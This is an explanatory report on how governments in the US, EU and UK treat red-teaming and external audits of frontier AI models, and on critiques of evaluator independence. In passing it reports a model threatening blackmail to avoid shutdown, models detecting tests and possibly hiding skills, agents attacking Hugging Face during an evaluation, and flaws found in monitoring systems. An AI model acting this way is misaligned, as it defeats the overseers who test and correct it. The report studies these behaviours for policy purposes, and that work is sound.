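A legislature can later drop the testing requirements it adopts. In May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a replacement law based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

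Biden's order went further than most early rules by requiring developers of models above a set amount of computing power to tell the federal government how those models performed in relevant red-team tests and what the developers had done in response. IAPP describes this as a duty to red-team, though the order's wording is closer to a duty to report. A company's own staff could run the tests. The order gave officials no new power to stop a release and didn't require anyone to publish the results.

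In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) records that he then ordered a new plan to strengthen American leadership and remove barriers to AI development. The revocation ended the only general requirement that developers give the government their red-team results. Compliance with Trump's June 2026 order on early access is voluntary.

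### A regulator that took part

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, tried red teaming before deciding whether to recommend it. Its staff interviewed experts, talked to firms with experience of the method and joined real exercises. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) sets out what they learned.

The Online Safety Act 2023 gave Ofcom a practical reason to study red teaming. It requires social media platforms and search services to assess the risks from illegal content and from content harmful to children, including the risks of any generative AI features that the Act covers. In Ofcom's example, a platform adds a chatbot that children are likely to use. Its red team might find that misspelled requests for pornography get past the filters, and the platform could then extend its list of forbidden prompts.

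Ofcom's list of limitations would be useful to anyone drafting a rule. Video and audio take longer to review than text, inexperienced reviewers misjudge answers, and exercises that use different attacks are hard to compare. Ofcom also named the legal obstacle to testing for child sexual abuse images, 16 months before ministers proposed a remedy.

The paper ends with ten good practices, including defining the harm before testing begins and keeping the option to abandon a launch if the weaknesses are excessive. The paper is not formal guidance, and no company has to follow it. Ofcom wrote that it might one day recommend red teaming in its codes of practice, but it first wanted to know more about the cost and the effects on users' privacy and freedom of expression.

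The exercises influenced Ofcom by teaching its staff what red teaming can and can't show. This is a different kind of influence from a finding that changes a decision, but it may still matter a good deal. If X reports to Ofcom in the Grok investigation that testers found nothing serious, staff who have sat through an exercise will presumably know to ask what the testers tried.

### Eight sets of rules compared

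The table covers rules that require outside checks and some that merely encourage them. "Results" includes audit reports as well as red-team findings.

| Rules, and their status in December 2026 | Who must test or accept a check | Must outsiders do it? | Who receives the results | Can the recipient act on them? | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US executive order (revoked) | Developers of the largest models had to report relevant tests | No | Federal government | No new power to stop a model | Nothing required |
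| EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 92 (in force) | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | No, but the AI Office can appoint outside experts | AI Office, on request or through its own evaluation | Yes; the Commission can fine a developer or restrict a model | No general duty to publish test results |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter (voluntary) | Developers that signed | Usually | AI Office | Yes, under the Act | Summaries where needed to manage the risk |
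| California's SB 53 (in force) | Large developers, under their own published frameworks | No | The public; a state emergency office gets summaries on internal use | Attorney General can seek fines for breaches of the law | Frameworks and summaries of results |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developers, under their own published frameworks | No | The public; a new state office gets incident reports | Fines for breaches of the law | Frameworks and summaries of results |
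| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed) | Nobody | Yes, if a developer chooses an audit | Normally the client; under SB 813 the state gets reports on verifiers' methods | State can withdraw a verifier's designation | Criteria for verifiers |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large and very large developers | Yes | Commerce Department and developer | Yes; can suspend a model in an emergency | Redacted reports |
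| White House accord (voluntary) | Six companies that signed | Yes, for the audit | No legal duty to send them to anyone | No | No legal duty to publish |

Of the rules in the table that already apply, only the European ones connect test results to an authority that can take a model off the market. The FRONTIER Act would do the same in the United States, and would specify in much more detail who must tell whom and by when. SB 53 and the RAISE Act work mainly through publicity. They require companies to describe their testing, so that journalists and legislators can notice when a company has done very little.

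The pharmacist who got an adult dose for a baby would gain little from any of these rules, because the frontier laws cover catastrophes. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a risk counts only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon, an attack or crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A chatbot that gives wrong infant doses in Portuguese, harming one child at a time, meets none of these conditions. She would do better to write to the medicines regulator, if her contract allows it.

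### The European Union's AI Office

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to document that testing. A model has systemic risk if its reach or abilities could cause large-scale harm. Company staff can do the testing, because the Act's list of required documents refers to "internal and/or external adversarial testing". Developers keep the documents ready in case the AI Office asks for them, so worrying results aren't automatically sent outside the company.

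Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model, either to check whether the developer is complying when documents alone aren't enough to tell, or to investigate a systemic risk. The office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A panel of scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the office a formal alert about a risk. If the evaluation finds a serious problem, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

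This resembles the position of the bank inspectors whom Anthropic compared with METR's embedded staff, since the developer can't refuse entry. An outside tester can't legally require the office to act, but she could take her evidence to a member of the scientific panel. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, so it has had only a few months to use them. It will need enough technical staff to do so. Prabhakar and colleagues warn that the EU's system depends on coordination between several institutions and on unfinished technical standards.

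The code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, includes the outside testing that Article 55 leaves optional. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched properly and couldn't find a suitable evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, though a company could exaggerate how thoroughly it searched.

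The signatories must send the AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it, including any available reports from the outside evaluators. Findings therefore routinely reach an official with enforcement powers, which is step 2 of the five-step scale, without a leak or a hearing. The chapter also requires signatories to give some independent evaluators free access after release and to promise not to sue them over their tests or publications if they meet certain conditions. This provides much of the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues had asked for.

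The code's weakness is that companies can decline to sign it. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 some other way, which might not involve outsiders.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require outside testing of models. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which must describe how they use third parties to assess those risks. When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which third parties were involved. A developer that used none could meet this requirement by saying so.

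California had twice come close to requiring more. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers hire independent auditors every year. An earlier version of SB 53 contained a similar requirement starting in 2030, but legislators removed it before passing the bill.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around the company's controls, but the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out. The FRONTIER Act has almost the same exclusion. The exclusion makes sense because without it, every successful test for deception might require an urgent report to the government, and companies would have a reason to test less. But it also means that much of what Apollo Research looks for can't be reported through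 the fastest channel to officials until a model does the same thing outside a test.

SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, which might help an independent tester. The state must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Developers must report incidents to a new office in the state's financial regulator within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. As under SB 53, developers must explain how they use outside assessors but are not required to use any.

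Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill, SB 315, before the first federal draft appeared in June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act group SB 315 with the California and New York laws as "closely related" statutes, and they wrote their bill partly to replace all three.

### Private verifiers with a public licence

An independent verification organisation is a private body that the government licenses to do the technical work of checking AI developers. The government decides which bodies are competent and independent enough, and can take the licence away from one that is careless or too friendly with its clients. Supporters hope that competing private bodies will keep up with the technology better than a government department could, and will be able to pay the salaries that good testers expect.

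The idea came partly from the industry. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Fathom, a non-profit, then became the main campaigner for verification organisations. It sponsored California's SB 813 when Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in 2025. That version gave developers a considerable incentive to seek certification, which would have helped protect them from lawsuits over injuries and damage caused by their models.

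Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it the first law of its kind in the country and says it carries out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel on AI. The law takes effect on 1 January, but the state's Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to write the criteria for designating verifiers.

Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit. The promised legal protection has also shrunk. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, a court can consider an audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

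Under California's SB 813, a designated organisation would have to report every year to the agency and the legislature. The report would cover its methods, changes to its application details, and changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. It wouldn't have to include what the organisation found. If a verifier discovered that a model would help a novice make a nerve agent, the verifier would have to describe how it tests for such things, but wouldn't have to report that the model had failed.

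AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. If California later makes audits compulsory, the two laws will already have given it a list of auditors and some agreed criteria, and it won't have to rely on whoever the developers choose.

Developers will have a say in those criteria because SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The companies have also promoted outside checks at the federal level. On the day Newsom signed the bills, OpenAI asked Congress for national rules on independent assessment. Developers probably support such arrangements both because they want safer competitors and because they would rather have a private verifier they helped design than a government inspector.

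### How a finding would travel under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security certify verification organisations. Cybersecurity Dive reported that their first draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June, would have given that job to CAISI, the US government institute. Fathom welcomed the July bill as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification.

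The bill creates two outside checks. Each large developer would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its published safety framework. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill partly because it divides the work this way.

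The difference matters for red-team findings. A company's framework might promise to test whether its model helps with cyberattacks, but only in English. If the company runs those tests, an auditor would confirm that it kept its promise. A verification organisation could report that the promise was inadequate because the model helps attackers who write in Russian.

The text, as printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out what would happen next:

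1. At least every six months, the verification organisation sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously. It lists any failures, the corrections it recommends, and any limits on what it could examine.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the organisation what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. The organisation then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
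4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If new information undermines an earlier report, the organisation has seven days to send a supplement to both of them. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

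The simultaneous delivery in the first step would be a large change from commissioned testing. The developer couldn't ask for softer wording before officials saw the report, or dismiss the tester before she had told anyone. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before the report was published. Under this bill, Anthropic could still protect trade secrets in the public version, but the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could read the original.

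The rules on who receives the yearly compliance audit are less clear. One clause requires the developer to send officials the redacted report. Another requires it to give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Together, they probably mean that the Under Secretary would receive the full audit but the Attorney General would not.

Officials who thought a redaction in a verifier's report went too far could ask the Under Secretary to review it. The bill doesn't give the verifier that right, whereas METR can publicly challenge Anthropic's redactions under the October 2026 terms. The reports would also be exempt from freedom of information requests, so the bill would do more to inform the government than the public.

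The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, after a written finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order could come before the full finding and would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones would be crimes.

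The Commerce Department had none of these procedures when Amazon's jailbreak led it to impose export controls on Fable 5. A written finding would have shown the public how much weight officials gave to a disputed result. But requiring one might also have prevented the order, because the department would have had to show a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and Anthropic argued that other models could do the same thing. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only through this section, though the department could perhaps still impose export controls by claiming another reason.

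Verification organisations would have a strong incentive to report the weaknesses they find. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix, which the developer had failed to carry out. The threat of lawsuits from disaster victims would be a much weaker incentive, because victims could sue only for deliberate misconduct that led to death or serious injury.

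The duties of a verification organisation do not specifically include attacking a model. An applicant for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. The organisation could subcontract parts of the work, so a specialist red team such as Irregular might do the attacking. The red team's finding could then reach the Secretary, but only after the verifier had weighed it against a difficult standard. The bill defines acceptable protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a red team has no particular skill in estimating benefits.

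### The White House accord

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee it. It is not legally binding.

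A board committee could be useful to an auditor. When Nathan Labenz took his worries about GPT-4 to OpenAI's board, he found one member who had never used the model. A committee with a duty to hear outside auditors might have been better prepared, but that is still influence inside the company, at step 1. The accord may have encouraged OpenAI to sign its November agreements with four evaluators, although Altman had already promised to let evaluators in. The accord gives officials no power to act if one of those evaluators finds something alarming.

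### State laws and the next Congress

As of December, no available record showed the FRONTIER Act leaving committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, which is a better start than most AI bills get.

The bill's supporters have since changed their minds about state laws. The July version would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers to undergo outside audits, report incidents or be transparent about catastrophic risk. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text was still unpublished. Under the new outline, Illinois or New York could require more outside testing than Congress does, or have the results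 sent to more people.

The industry would rather have one set of national AI rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, though the figure depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. The Trump administration has tried to achieve some of this without Congress, through a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission can cancel state laws.

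At a panel in Washington on 1 December, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, a Republican, wasn't confident of one either. Fiefia said that lawmakers in his state were considering compulsory audits and how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who leads the industry association, wanted lawmakers to decide first what an audit would measure and against which standard. California's agency has until 2028 to decide that for its verifiers, while the FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days.

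## Whether the findings are sound and independent enough to support rules

Researchers don't agree on what a good test of an AI model looks like, and someone has to decide that before California or Congress can tell auditors what to measure. A company that loses money over a test result will also ask who paid for the test. Both problems matter more for a rule than for advice. A hospital can install its updates based on a rough result, but a regulator who takes a product off the market may have to defend the evidence in court.

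### Six exercises with little in common

In the title of their 2024 paper, Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked whether red teaming was a "silver bullet" or "security theater", a show of protection that reassures people without making them safer. They compared six publicly reported exercises. In five, companies tested their own systems: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher language model, and Anthropic's first two Claude models. The sixth was the 2023 event at DEF CON.

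Some organisers hand-picked experts, others used paid crowdworkers or conference visitors, and DeepMind used language models to carry out the attacks. Crowdworkers and visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two companies reported six or seven months of testing before release. Only half the organisers published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they found, and none published the full cost.

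All six exercises found problems, including some that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. None led to a decision not to release the model. Companies often gave so few details of their fixes that Feffer's team couldn't tell whether the fixes dealt with the problems. The team also argued that a company's own staff may never recommend blocking a release, but outsiders who would recommend it usually can't enforce it.

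Six cases chosen from public reports can't represent everything companies do in private, and all six date from 2023 or earlier. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is far more detailed than anything in the sample. But OpenAI itself decided which jailbreaks were serious enough to count, so the complaint about missing standards still applies.

The same team also sorted 104 research papers by the kind of harm they tested for. Of these, 69 tested only for harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech. Just 19 tested only for behaviour that almost everyone would call a failure, such as leaking private data or writing insecure code. This balance is awkward for regulators, because a rule is easier to enforce if the company accepts that the behaviour is a fault.

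Most flaws that researchers reported to developers persisted. One exception was an attack that made ChatGPT reveal some of its training data. OpenAI made the attack less likely to work and changed its terms of use to forbid it, but only after the researchers published their findings, which they did 90 days after first telling the company.

Feffer and colleagues would keep red teaming, but they object to using it as a catch-all answer to regulators' concerns, which they say "verges on security theater". They suggest that organisers settle questions such as which version of the model they are testing and how much risk is acceptable before testing starts. Afterwards, organisers should report what the exercise cost, whether it met its goals and what changed as a result. A government could require most of this now, since it doesn't depend on scientific advances.

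### What companies told NIST

President Biden's executive order told NIST to help write guidelines for red teaming, and in December 2023 NIST asked the public for advice. Feffer's team read the replies and found that companies and civil society groups agreed that red teaming needed a clear definition. Google said people used the term for many kinds of safety test, which it called "confusing and potentially counter-productive". OpenAI and Mozilla wanted NIST to distinguish tests of a model from tests of the whole product built around it.

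Google, Intel, Mozilla and the Center for AI Safety disagreed about the role of outsiders in red teaming. Google wanted guidelines to require or recommend external red teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible", and did not explain how to judge feasibility. Intel suggested starting with technical staff and professional red teamers, then adding specialists in other fields as needed, to control costs. Mozilla called for independent testing and for tools to help outsiders do it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wanted teams to include experienced jailbreakers and people representative of the product's users.

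Google also argued that developers needn't publish many of the flaws that red teams find, unless users need to act on them or someone has already exploited them to harm users. A similar custom in computer security protects people while a flaw is unfixed. But under that rule, a developer that corrected the pharmacist's Portuguese dose before release wouldn't have to publish anything, and a regulator wouldn't learn that chatbots can fail this way.

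Cost and the safety of unreleased models are fair concerns, but these companies were advising the government on how closely outsiders should examine their own products. Smaller firms used their replies to advertise testing services. In a law journal article, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) describe a tension throughout the field, where the companies that make and sell AI also help design and promote the tests. The companies use the results in marketing, present testing as a form of governance, and cite it in arguments over whether regulation is necessary.

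### Why a pass proves so little

Red teaming can prove that a model has a weakness but can't guarantee that it has none, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote after a workshop with researchers, officials and companies. But people often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe.

Suppose testers ask a chatbot for a dangerous recipe 500 times and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 500 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)^500, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. So even a perfect score can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. (Three divided by the number of trials gives a good approximation of this upper limit.) At a 0.6% failure rate, a chatbot that received a million such requests a day would answer about 6,000 of them, and a single attacker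 who tried 500 times would have a 95% chance of getting the recipe at least once.

Even this calculation overstates what the test shows, because it holds only if the testers' prompts resemble the ones attackers will use, and attackers look for whatever the testers missed. Half a million refusals in English would not have revealed the Khmer prompt that worked on the first attempt in Singapore.

A law that lets a company release any model that passes a test has a weak foundation, and it gives the company a reason to aim at the test instead of at safety. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that once something depends on a measure, people start to optimise the measure and it stops tracking what it was meant to track. Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, describe developers training models to do well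 on benchmarks that poorly reflect ordinary use.

A failed test is a better trigger for legal duties than a passed one. A failure that a second team can reproduce is enough to justify a duty to fix it, report it or restrict the product, without anyone having to prove that the model is otherwise safe. When testers find no failures, a rule could require the company to publish who they were, how long they had and which version they attacked, to show how hard they tried.

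To make such records more useful, CSET suggests that testers attack a version of the model without safeguards alongside the protected one, to show what the safeguards add. It also suggests counting how many characters testers have to change in a forbidden prompt before it works. If a prompt needed five changes last year and 200 this year, the protection against that kind of attack has probably improved. Repeating the tests also matters, because each one describes a model at a single moment. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that American public law, including procurement law, already authorizes continuing evaluation, so agencies may not need a new statute to move beyond one-off tests.

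### Failures that testers worked hard to produce

A positive result can also mislead. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave AI models access to a fictional man's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* notes that the story was mentioned in Congress and most coverage failed to explain that the researchers had set out to make the model commit blackmail. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, described blocking the model's other options one by one, for example by adding that the chief executive was on a plane and couldn't be reached.

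That July, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute said that many tests for scheming, the kind of deception that Apollo Research studies, relied on anecdotes, had no control conditions, and led people to exaggerated conclusions. It compared them to 1970s studies in which researchers, excited about talking to apes, read too much into chimpanzees' use of signs. David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, said the report showed that the tests were "effectively designed to grab headlines".

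Lynch's defence was that people needed to see what the risks looked like, and that a shocking demonstration was a good way to show them. Such a demonstration is sound evidence that a model can blackmail someone under pressure, but poor evidence that it will do so in a real office. Legislators would need evidence of what models do in real offices to justify, say, a ban on giving AI agents access to company email. Evidence that a model can blackmail someone might be enough for a less burdensome rule, such as a duty to keep logs of what the agents send.

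### Results that don't carry over to real use

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from results beyond the specific settings of a test. This gets harder as testers move from a single model to a product, and then to many agents working together, because each step adds more things that can change the outcome. "It's a mess," said Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford.

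In a randomised trial run by METR, software developers who used AI tools took longer to finish their tasks, although people had expected the tools to speed them up. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, use this case to warn that an agent which does well in the laboratory may not help anyone at work. Tests could also underestimate dangerous skills, since a model that fails a simulated attack might succeed with an experienced criminal guiding it.

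Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, judged current evaluation methods insufficient because fixed benchmarks may not measure what they claim to and case-by-case testing rarely scales up. Several of them worked for AI companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, so the criticism comes partly from within the industry. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*, reported after a workshop that year that many existing practices were ill-suited to agents that act on their own over long periods.

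Findings are also less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that work by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic has shown that advanced models can tell tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason strategically about how to respond. A model might hide a skill during a test or act more cooperatively than it otherwise would. Regulators faced a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose cars were found in 2015 to contain software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they ran. O'Brien wants policymakers to make sure that people can still read models' reasoning, and to strengthen safeguards that work after release.

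### Apollo's case for access before release, and a reply

Commissioned tests usually take place on a nearly finished model, shortly before its public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) called such testing necessary but insufficient and recommended tests earlier in development. OpenAI's agents, for example, carried out the attack on Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so even a perfect test of the released product would have come too late to prevent it.

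Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why late tests are inadequate. A model may do serious harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent, which nobody can test by questioning a chatbot. Models may also behave well because they detect that they are being tested, so Apollo Research wants evaluators to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

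Apollo also proposes that outsiders review training runs. A developer can't publicly prove that its training didn't reward deception without revealing trade secrets, but an independent reviewer could read the records and publish only the conclusion. Reviewers who worked with several companies could also build up expertise that no single company has much commercial reason to develop. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can, and that reviewers would build up this expertise only if such reviews became normal across the industry. Apollo would get more work if they did, but its reasoning may still be right.

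GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* supports much of this. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

The think tank Brookings cautions in *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) that evaluators' new access does not by itself produce useful results, and asks how to make sure it does. METR's investigators, for example, had six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents to get through the transcripts. Chen and colleagues point out that such tools need testing themselves. Access may also end before anyone checks that reported flaws have been fixed. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI said it had patched the production flaws that METR and Redwood found in its monitoring system over the summer, but the evaluators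 had not verified the fixes.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific claims by the developer, so that everyone knows in advance what the evaluators' access is for.

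OpenAI has agreed to an assessment of this kind. Apollo will examine four claims, which Mowshowitz reproduces: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developer, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo could refute the second or third claim with one good example, but if it finds none, it can only report how thoroughly it searched.

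How closely Apollo can investigate depends on OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed models, periods and questions. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. It also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. This access is much narrower than what Apollo called for in September, so the exercise will be a weak test of Apollo's own theory.

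### Who pays and who can say no

Testers can lose money, access or future work if a company dislikes what they write. The amount at stake varies a good deal.

| Tester | Who pays | Whose permission it needs | What an unwelcome report could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network | OpenAI | OpenAI | Invitations to later projects |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | The contract, and perhaps other business |
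| METR, after the Hugging Face attack | METR itself, with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI | OpenAI | Future access |
| UK AI Security Institute | The UK government | The developer, before release | Early access to models |
| Government Accountability Office, testing chatbots for Senator Hassan | The US government | None | Very little |

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, before it announced METR's terms in October 2026. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, formed under a December 2025 partnership, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture has staff and experience with large organisations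 that a small non-profit lacks. But a harsh report could damage a relationship worth far more than the evaluation, and even an honest favourable report will look suspect.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, and Anthropic has discussed pilots with other non-profits that would use their own money. These evaluators would still depend on the company for access. NPR describes the relationship as lopsided, since there are no uniform rules and the evaluator needs the company more than the company needs any particular evaluator. METR and Redwood have admitted that they worried about discouraging other companies when they drafted their report on the Hugging Face attack. They felt this pressure even though OpenAI had not paid them, and payment would have added to it.

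### Too close to the companies, or too close to a cause

Some critics think evaluators are part of the industry they judge. In *Evaluating AI capabilities*, Torchbearer Community summarises an argument by its co-founder Gabriel Alfour that evaluators rely on AI companies for access, timing and confidentiality terms, and share staff and a culture with them. For instance, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. These ties can bias a report without any threat from the company, because people find it hard to believe the worst of former colleagues. They can also help, because someone who has trained large models knows where to look for problems and which excuses to doubt.

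Other critics say evaluators have the opposite bias because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement regard AI as a possible threat to human survival. Ajeya Cotra of METR, for example, previously worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker closely associated with it. These critics argue that evaluators look for signs of catastrophe because they and their donors already expect one, and because a reassuring result would make their work seem less urgent.

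The complaint is partly fair about the choice of subject. Evaluators have put much effort into studying rogue agents and biological weapons, and comparatively little into problems such as chatbots giving wrong drug doses in Portuguese. The frontier laws have the same emphasis. But the complaint explains the evaluators' results less well. METR agreed with Anthropic in 2025 that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, and its trial of coding tools suggested that AI was less useful than people had thought. An organisation determined to frighten the public could have withheld both findings. However, someone who thinks METR is too friendly with Anthropic could cite the low-risk finding as proof.

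Neither complaint is enough to judge whether a particular finding is true. Critics can check public evidence regardless of what the author's friends believe. Motives matter most when readers have to trust the conclusion without being able to check the evidence, as with METR's heavily redacted assessment in November.

### The evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September 2026, six days after the first pledges to embed evaluators, an industry group published AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It set five conditions:

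1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and don't make any payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company admits several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to narrow redactions within a time limit. They can speak directly to the company's board.
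4. Companies don't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a conclusion.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, including candid private conversations with employees.

Accenture's joint business with Anthropic appears to breach the first condition, as Tom's Guide also observes. OpenAI's control over whom Apollo may interview falls short of the fifth. The letter has no legal force, but officials can use its conditions to assess any company's announcement.

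Several signatories have an interest in the outcome because they lead organisations that companies would hire or admit as testers. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the forum, works at Transluce, one of the four evaluators with a new agreement at OpenAI. But the list also includes Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, so support for independent testing evidently extends beyond the effective altruism movement.

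### Money, rivals and licences

The letter doesn't address how to fund an evaluator that has just embarrassed a company. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could choose which evaluator tests which company. An evaluator that criticised Anthropic would then lose nothing when Anthropic's next contract came up. But the companies would still control access, and they would want a say in who ran the fund.

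Public funding makes red teamers depend on politicians instead of developers for money. The government-backed exercise in Arlington produced a report that has never been published, and the unflattering results CAISI published about a Chinese company matched the administration's existing views. Legislators could reduce the risk of political interference by fixing budgets for several years and setting publication dates in advance. A government institute would still need developers' consent to test unreleased models, unless the law gave it a right of access like the AI Office's.

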